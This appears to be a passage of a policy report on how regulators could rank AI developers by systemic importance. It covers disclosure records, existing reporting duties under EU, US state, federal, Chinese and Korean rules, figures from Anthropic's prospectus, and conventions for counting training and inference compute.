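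The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, whom a high spending threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. That gap is tolerable in a ranking by importance, because a small developer can be dangerous even if little depends on it. It would be more serious to miss a company that spends little on research but runs models for a very large number of people, so an entry test for a ranking would need to cover deployment as well as research spending.

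Company totals lose detail. A supervisor who learns that a developer has a billion users still does not know whether they all rely on one model. The form could include a breakdown by model in separate rows beneath the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow for combining model-level and company-level criteria, such as in a rule that covers any company with at least one model above a compute threshold and applies to the company's conduct as a whole.

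### Whether developers would report voluntarily

The longest record of developers' willingness to disclose is an annual index that academic researchers started in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their flagship model's final training run. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

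The fall in the average probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers rewrote most of the index, made several indicators stricter and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

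Of the companies that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy. A compulsory form would settle the first two objections by defining who must report, and companies could no longer decline because they were too busy.

Islam and Zaman found a similar pattern when they compared 24 pairs of successive releases. They counted 38 cases in which the later release no longer met a criterion the earlier one had met, and 28 in which it met a criterion the earlier one had not. On compute, there were ten losses and six gains. All the models in their sample have downloadable weights, so the developers are, in that respect at least, among the more open ones.

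Some companies do disclose more when asked. When the index team asked companies to write their own reports in 2024, 14 did, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. IBM and Writer earned full marks on compute in 2025, which suggests that disclosure is commercially possible. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, announced that five leading developers had answered its survey for the first time.

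Asking developers for figures sometimes works, but how much a sample total misses depends on which developers don't disclose theirs. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it. In the invented example, the missing developer would be B, with 30% of the total, rather than a firm with 1%.

A ranking with consequences would probably make this worse. If a high score brought extra duties, a developer that reported would score higher whenever a large rival did not report. A's score, for instance, would rise from 4,000 to 5,714. Cautious lawyers at A and B would each advise waiting for the other to report first. Some developers might report anyway because they want to look large to investors, but a sample of firms that like their results would be no better. A reporting duty that covered all developers at once would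 remove this reason to wait.

### How far outside estimates can go

Epoch AI has already produced something close to a compute ranking without mandatory reporting. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosed computing capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch allows for rounding and for uncertainty about whether that figure includes cooling and other overheads, then converts power into chips using the mix that Nvidia sold in each period. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gave 1.64 million. The gap was larger for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate was about a third higher than the power estimate.

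The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The one for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. For Meta, the researchers had to guess how the company split its compute between its AI laboratory and recommending posts and advertisements, and they call their range "pretty rough". The range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure is 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 for DeepMind and 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 for OpenAI, so either could have been larger.

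That uncertainty affects the other laboratories' scores too, because all the scores share a denominator. With the other four laboratories held at their medians, DeepMind's score could be anywhere from 1,816 to 3,594 basis points. As DeepMind's score rose across that range, OpenAI's would fall from 3,139 to 2,457, even though OpenAI's own figures stayed the same.

The explorer's coverage is also limited. It began with American developers, which Epoch AI attributes to its progress so far, not its priorities. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership do not fill the gap, because *AI Chip Owners* puts companies based in China into a single category and leaves out smuggled chips. Ranking by ownership would also give a very different order, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, while OpenAI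 and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

The estimates still leave little doubt that these five laboratories belong in any first reporting sample, and they suggest that SpaceXAI was probably the smallest of the five in 2025. A supervisor could also check returns against them. But they cannot replace the returns altogether, because they are most precise where a company has already disclosed something, and OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Bank supervisors also estimate missing figures, but only to fill occasional gaps.

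### Why transparency and safety grades are different

Private organisations can already rank AI developers every year without compulsory reporting because they measure something other than share. In the transparency index, a company that doesn't report a figure loses a point, and every other company's score stays the same. In a ranking by share, the same missing figure would raise every other company's score.

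The transparency index covers compute and users, but it awards points for disclosure. A company that published an adequate count of a thousand users would earn the same point as one that published a billion. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These scores indicate how open the companies are and shouldn't be used to compare how much damage their failures would do.

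Safety grades measure conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts used public documents and survey answers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The reviewers also found that four of the leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

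A developer's systemic importance is separate from how carefully it operates. Bank supervisors make the same distinction. A G-SIB score does not account for how likely a bank is to fail, so good management does not lower it. Someone deciding where to send inspectors would want both the safety grade and the measure of importance, because averaging them would hide the most worrying case, a developer with poor practices and many dependents.

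### Which rankings need compulsory reports

Transparency and safety grades can continue without compulsory reports, although better data would improve them. A rough ordering by compute can also continue, as long as it includes the ranges and no duties depend on whether a company is third or fourth. A register of companies that spend more than a fixed amount needs only each company's own figure, not a total across companies. An authority would still need the power to demand that figure from a private company that does not publish its accounts.

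A ranking like the Basel Committee's has stricter data requirements, because omitting one developer can change the obligations of the others. Voluntary figures might be enough for a trial run if every large developer took part and used the same definitions. Once the ranking had consequences, the compilers would need a common form that every developer large enough to noticeably affect the total was required to complete.

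## What AI developers already have to report

No government appears to require AI developers to report their total compute, deployment and users on a common form. Developers already send regulators technical files, safety plans, incident reports and notices about large models, and those listed on a stock exchange publish financial statements. Most of this material describes a model in words or is prompted by a single event, such as a release. Only a few existing requirements produce anything close to the regular, comparable totals needed to rank developers by share.

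### What the European Union collects

Among the laws in force, the *EU AI Act* comes closest to standardized reporting. It requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to record training compute in a file that a regulator can demand. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into a more strictly regulated class, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that does. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

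The EU AI Act's legal definition, quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, ties systemic risk to what a model can do, which differs from how bank supervisors use the word "systemic". A new model could therefore be classed as posing systemic risk before anyone depended on it.

The table lists the main duties. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

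| Duty | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a model above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it | The Commission | The model's name, on a list the Commission must keep |
| Keep technical documentation | Continuously, with updates | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Inform companies that build on the model | When the model becomes available to them, with updates | Those companies | Nothing required |
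| Summarise the training data | At release | The public | The summary |
| File a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model (signatories of the code of practice) | Around release and after major changes | The AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |

The figures of most interest are in the technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act must include the number of weights in the model, the compute used to train it, the training time and the energy consumed. The code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, provides a Model Documentation Form for recording them. Signatories give the AI Office their training compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but give national authorities only the order of magnitude. They also explain how they measured the compute.

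For inference, developers report on the form how much compute the model needs for a benchmark task, but not how much it uses in a year. Suppose two models each need 5 × 10^17 FLOP for the task, and customers run the equivalent of a billion such tasks a year on one and a hundred billion on the other. Both developers enter the same number, although annual inference compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the first model and 5 × 10^28 for the second. Developers also list the channels through which they distribute the model, but not how many people use each.

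Most relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still requires companies outside the code to keep the documentation, but they can choose its format.

The European Commission has received information under these rules since August 2025 and has discussed compliance with developers. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still prefers to begin with discussion.

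The AI Office could not simply add up the compute figures, even if it had every developer's file. Each file covers one model, so the sum would double-count shared base models. A training run may also span two years, and the documentation does not split its compute between them. A model that a developer uses only internally and never places on the EU market may have no file, since the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

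The Commission could fix the differences in method under Article 53(5) of the Act, which lets it prescribe how developers calculate compute and energy, with the stated aim of making their documentation comparable and verifiable. It would do so through a delegated act, a rule that fills in the details of a law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This would not solve the other problems, but the EU could standardise the most useful number it collects without passing a new law.

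### Annex XIII as a list of indicators

When the Commission considers classifying a model as a systemic risk by its own decision, it must weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Of the rules in force, this annex looks most like the Basel Committee's list of indicators. The criteria below come from Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The last column contains an assessment of whether a compiler could add the figures across companies.

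| Criterion | Measure | Could a compiler add it up? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Number of weights | Yes, but the sum would indicate little about importance |
| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens (fragments of text) | Size only, and developers divide text into tokens differently |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy | Yes, if every developer uses FLOP and the same method |
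| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text, images, biological sequences and so on | No |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmarks, autonomy, available tools | No |
| (f) Reach | Registered business users in the EU | Perhaps, after a definition |
| (g) End users | Registered end users | Perhaps, after a definition |

Under criterion (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established there. This threshold works as a trigger but is a poor measure of reach, because models available to 12,000 and 1.2 million business users both meet it.

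The words "made available" also allow two very different counts. Suppose a cloud provider with 50,000 business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue, and 400 of them try it in the first month. The developer could report 50,000, the number of customers that can use the model, or 400, the number that have. Under the first count, the model meets the presumption on the day it enters the catalogue.

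The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria. The Basel Committee's method gives each indicator a set weight, while the European Commission weighs its criteria case by case. According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. That flexibility suits a decision about one model, but two officials given the same figures might rank the same companies differently.

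Annex XIII also does not require regular filings. It lists criteria for the Commission to consider, and a developer may never have to count its registered users unless the Commission asks. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may specify and update these criteria by delegated act, so it could define a registered business user and set a date for the count. It probably could not require annual company-wide filings this way, because the criteria are for deciding about individual models.

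### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change how easy these figures are to obtain. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Annexes XI to XIII are also unchanged, as is the power to revise Annex XIII, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

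Under the change to Article 56, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act. Such approval might have given the documentation form wider force. EU legislators reasoned, in a recital in the official text on EUR-Lex, that these codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. A developer's own chatbot is one example. Officials investigating such a system may enter business premises, examine books and data, question staff and appoint outside auditors. They can also fine a company for supplying false information.

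These powers let the regulator collect information closer to the products where developers have most of their direct users, but they are meant for investigating compliance, not compiling statistics. The regulation allows information collected under them to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. Ranking developers by systemic importance is not one of the Act's existing tasks, so an authority would probably need a separate legal basis to reuse the data for a ranking.

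### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP would not bring a company under this law, but the company would have to notify the European Commission. Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

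A large developer publishes a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and reviews it every year. With each new frontier model, it publishes a transparency report giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

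SB 53 also requires large developers to send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Few rules require regular reporting on internal deployment. But a developer can comply with a few paragraphs about risk, without saying how many staff or AI agents use the model or how much inference compute they use. The public does not see the summaries. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents.

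New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties in New York, with the heavier one for large developers. Developers must report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Each report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

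Counting these reports would be a bad way to estimate a developer's size. A company that reports ten incidents might have more users than one that reports two, but it might also have better monitoring or weaker safeguards.

New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires office addresses, a contact and the company's owners. Privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while publicly traded ones must list only holders of at least 50%. The payments news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration had opened.

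A register would help a compiler find the companies that should report, which is the first step toward a complete sample. It would not show their relative size, because every company above the $500 million revenue threshold registers in the same way, whether its revenue is $600 million or $60 billion.

The department might be able to ask for more. It has broad rulemaking authority over the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this authority sits with a new office within the department. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the state also plans for the office to publish annual reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with standard returns. It is unclear whether a court would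 let it use an AI safety law to demand regular compute and user figures.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar. It also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

### Federal reporting, abandoned and proposed

The federal government once came closer than any state to collecting figures from AI developers at regular intervals. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

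It also covered anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster. The initial threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. Owners had to report the cluster's location and computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel reports from developers.

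In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make this reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it had done a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the training, the protection and ownership of the weights, and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected that at most 15 companies would have to report.

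This was the closest any government had come to proposing a bank return for AI developers, since companies would have been legally required to file on fixed dates. But it would not have produced company totals. A company with ten separate clusters of 90,000 such chips each would have had 900,000 chips and no cluster to report, while a company with a single cluster of 110,000 would have had to file. The proposal also would not have required companies to report how many users they had.

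President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and, three days later, ordered a review of the actions taken under it. The bureau never finalised its rule. Although the reporting system ended, legislators now use its 10^26 threshold to decide which developers a law covers, without asking how far above it those developers are.

By August 2026 there were several proposals for a federal replacement. Congress was weighing many measures, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI also describes the Trump administration as regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Blocking releases this way would give officials some information about individual models, but it would not produce a published series of figures.

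ARI's plan would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model at 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A new laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training but earned only $50 million would qualify, although its revenue would be too low for the heavier tier of the state laws. The spending test seems better for a ranking because it covers a fast-growing company before it has large sales.

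Covered developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures about how far AI was automating their own research, using metrics an auditor could check. They would report material changes within four business days, as US listed companies must for many major events. The government would publish only an annual aggregate report. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developers' safety practices.

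If Congress adopted this plan, its quarterly metrics could become the first standard figures on internal deployment. They would still omit most of the data needed to rank developers, because ARI designed them to warn the government about automated research and did not include counts of outside users or customers.

### China, South Korea and the OECD

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative AI service that is offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration had counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. It publishes lists with each service's name, provider and filing date, but not its number of users.

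South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. These operators must submit their risk management results to the science ministry. The decree also includes an unusual test based on users, which requires a foreign company to have a representative in the country if its AI services averaged at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year. Large revenue can trigger the same requirement.

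Unlike Annex XIII, the Korean user test specifies a population, a unit and a period, but it still yields only a yes or no for each company. It also relies on each company to count its own users correctly to determine whether the duty applies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire about practices such as risk assessment, security and transparency, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025.

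The framework shows that companies from several countries will answer the same questions in public. But the questions are open-ended, so one developer may write a page about its testing and another a paragraph. Adding a few numerical questions would be technically easy, but it would change what companies volunteered for, and some might leave.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Stock-market rules produce the most detailed public figures, although legislators wrote the rules for investors. A company selling shares to the US public must publish a prospectus with audited accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy.

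Revenue is the most standardised figure. Accounting rules define it, and auditors examine the annual accounts. But Anthropic and OpenAI have different cloud contracts, which affect how much of a sale each company books as revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

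A figure from a press release can be much less comparable. Anthropic had earlier announced run-rate revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A run rate scales sales from a short recent period up to a full year. Actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Both figures can be right when sales grow this fast, but a compiler who used Anthropic's run rate and a rival's annual revenue would give Anthropic nearly twice its proper weight.

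Tully gives Anthropic's compute in dollars, with a cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic divides revenue by this cost and calls the result "compute efficiency", which rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08. The name could mislead readers looking for a technical measure. The ratio would rise if chips did more work per dollar, but also if Anthropic raised its prices, so nobody can calculate from it how many FLOP the company used.

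Commitments to buy future compute are even harder to determine, and three accounts of the prospectus give different totals. The total is up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), $630 billion in Tully's article, and roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Parekh also arrives at about $800 billion, including $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom and $115 billion with Google Cloud. The highest total is about 41% above the lowest, probably because the writers included different contracts. A template would need to specify which contracts count.

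Cancellation terms alone can change such a total by tens of billions of dollars. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, after a lower initial rate. At the full rate, that comes to about $45 billion over three years. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the amount Anthropic cannot avoid is closer to $4 billion.

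Other contracts state capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This capacity is to be supplied in the future, so adding it to capacity a rival already operates would combine planned and actual figures.

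The prospectus reports 11,900 business customers that each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Futurum had earlier reported more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year. Anthropic chose both cut-offs, and a rival could choose different ones. A bank with 50,000 employees using Anthropic's model, Claude, and a small firm that runs it heavily in a single product each count as one customer.

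Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish quarterly and annual accounts, so the revenue series will continue. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, listed in June 2026, and investors expect OpenAI to follow in 2027, as Parekh reported.

If more AI developers listed their shares, the financial data would improve, but it would still not be enough to rank developers by systemic importance. Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from how much they depend on a service. A free chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users and little revenue, and a developer that gives away its model weights may earn nothing from the companies that rely on them.

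### Which figures line up

The final table compares the rules with the quantities a ranking would need. "Partly comparable" means that companies use the same unit but differ in method, coverage or period. No rule produces user counts that can be compared across companies.

| Rule or source | Compute | Deployment | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification and documentation | Training FLOP for each model; partly comparable | Release date and distribution channels; not a quantity | None |
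| EU Annex XIII | FLOP or substitutes; partly comparable if in FLOP | Availability to EU business users; undefined | Registered end users; undefined |
| California and New York | Above 10^26 or not | Descriptions of releases and of risks from internal use | None |
| Illinois | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | None |
| China's public lists | None | Names of services; comparable only as a list | None |
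| South Korea | Above 10^26 or not | Results of risk management; narrative | Above a million a day or not, for foreign companies |
| OECD framework (voluntary) | No standard quantity | Narrative answers | No standard quantity |
| US proposal of 2024 (lapsed) | Large training runs and clusters; partly comparable | None | None |
| ARI plan of 2026 (not law) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million or not | Metrics on automated research; definitions still to come | None |
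| US stock-market filings | Costs and commitments in dollars; not comparable as compute | Revenue; largely comparable between listed companies that report AI separately | Customer counts with company-chosen cut-offs; not comparable |

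## Measuring compute the same way everywhere

Compute is closer to having a common unit than deployment or users are, because most rules that ask developers about compute use FLOP. But two developers can both report correct FLOP figures that measure different things. A template would have to specify which activity to count, how to calculate its compute and which company reports it.

### Four meanings of compute

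The table shows four quantities for one invented developer.

| Quantity | What it covers | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for one model | The work that produced that model, however long it took | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Research and training compute | All training runs and experiments in a year | 10^26 FLOP |
| Inference compute | All use of trained models in a year | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
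| Computing capacity | What the chips could do at full speed on a given date | 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second |

The first three rows measure work done, while capacity measures work the chips could do. At full speed for a year, this developer's chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. They performed 5 × 10^26, or 32% of that, because chips spend much of their time idle or waiting for data.

The final training runs of released models are usually a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released.

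These shares are rough. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and leaving out its model family would cut MiniMax's share to 12.2%. They are also shares of spending, and final runs use more of a chip's capacity than experiments do. If final runs used 35% of the chips' peak speed and other research used 15%, then final runs that received 10% of the spending would account for about 21% of the FLOP. A compiler therefore couldn't reliably convert research budgets into compute.

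### Two ways to calculate a training run

The architecture method counts the operations that the model's design requires. Language models process text as tokens. For each token, training involves a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Weights are also known as parameters, so the formula is:

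**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

For an invented model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method starts from the chips instead:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose the developer trained the same model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds:

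10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Real figures seldom agree this closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study recommends that developers report both results and combine them with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, but its annex recommends a harmonic mean. For results of 1.0 and 1.4, these averages are 1.18 and 1.17, so the choice of average matters much less than having every developer use the same one.

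The architecture method can give a badly wrong figure if a developer counts the wrong parameters. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the invented model had 1.6 × 10^12 parameters in total and used an eighth of them for each token, putting the total into the formula would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times too much. The formula also leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

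The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%, which would put the invented run between 1.0 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can measure their own utilisation, but they often do so by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need. The hardware method then reuses the architecture formula, so agreement between the two results is weak evidence that either is right.

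Two smaller counting conventions also need rules. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and counting that step as one operation instead of two would halve the total. To save memory, developers may discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating a whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, so a count of the operations the chips perform would be a third higher for the same model.

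Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because developers guard their model designs and the size of their training data more closely than their chip use. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. A developer filling in a template has both sets of figures, so it could reasonably report both results and explain any large gap.

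Inference needs only the forward pass, so by the same reasoning its compute is about 2 × active parameters × tokens processed. If customers and staff put 10^15 tokens through the invented model in a year, its inference compute would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times its training compute.

Peak chip speed is a poor substitute for this count because inference also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

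### What belongs in the total

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who must comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. An annex explains how to count the training compute that can trigger the Act's notification duty. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

The next table adds other activities to the invented model's main training run and applies the European Commission's rules to them.

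| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 18.0 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 4.0 | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Failed run, abandoned after 15 days | 4.5 | Probably not |
| Evaluations and safety tests | 0.5 | No |
| Training a larger model used for distillation | 100.0 | No |

The total under these rules is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Including every row would give 1.3 × 10^26. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and counting that way would give about 1.9 × 10^25. One developer could therefore report three figures for the same model without miscounting, and the largest would be nearly seven times the smallest.

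**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes compute that helped only by teaching people something, such as exploratory research. That seems to exclude an abandoned run whose weights the developer threw away. If engineers instead restarted from a copy saved halfway through, the compute used up to that point would have contributed to the final model and should count.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the invented model generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 10^12 of them. Generating the attempts takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the updates take 1.2 × 10^24, so a developer that counted only the updates would leave out more than half the compute.

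The omission can be far larger. According to Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute choosing each training move as learning from it. By contrast, they estimate that an earlier stage of Llama 3's post-training, in which the model learned from example answers, added only about 1% to its pretraining compute.

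Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable, because generating attempts leaves much of a chip's computing capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, the invented model's reinforcement learning would occupy the cluster for 37 days. Assuming the main run's 35% utilisation for those days would raise the estimate from 3.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

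Developers often train a model on synthetic data, such as text that another model wrote. Suppose an in-house model with 10^12 active parameters generates 2 × 10^12 tokens, and the developer keeps a tenth of them. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all the tokens, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the developer had to generate the rejected ones to find the good ones. If the data are publicly accessible, the developer need not count this compute, since it may be impossible to distinguish the data from other public text.

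Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate any data that another model could reuse. They argue that a company should not look bigger than a rival just because it generated its data in-house and the rival bought the same kind of data. But they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the recital.

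In distillation, a smaller model learns by imitating a larger one. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Including it would raise the hypothetical total fivefold and, as with shared base models, would double-count that compute whenever several products learned from the same model. Running the larger model during distillation takes additional compute, which Erben and colleagues would count.

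If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission counts the compute behind all the weights in the combined model, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models may add little new capability. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule by hiding compute in the smaller components.

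**Number precision.** Chips can calculate faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The Commission, Epoch AI, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever the precision.

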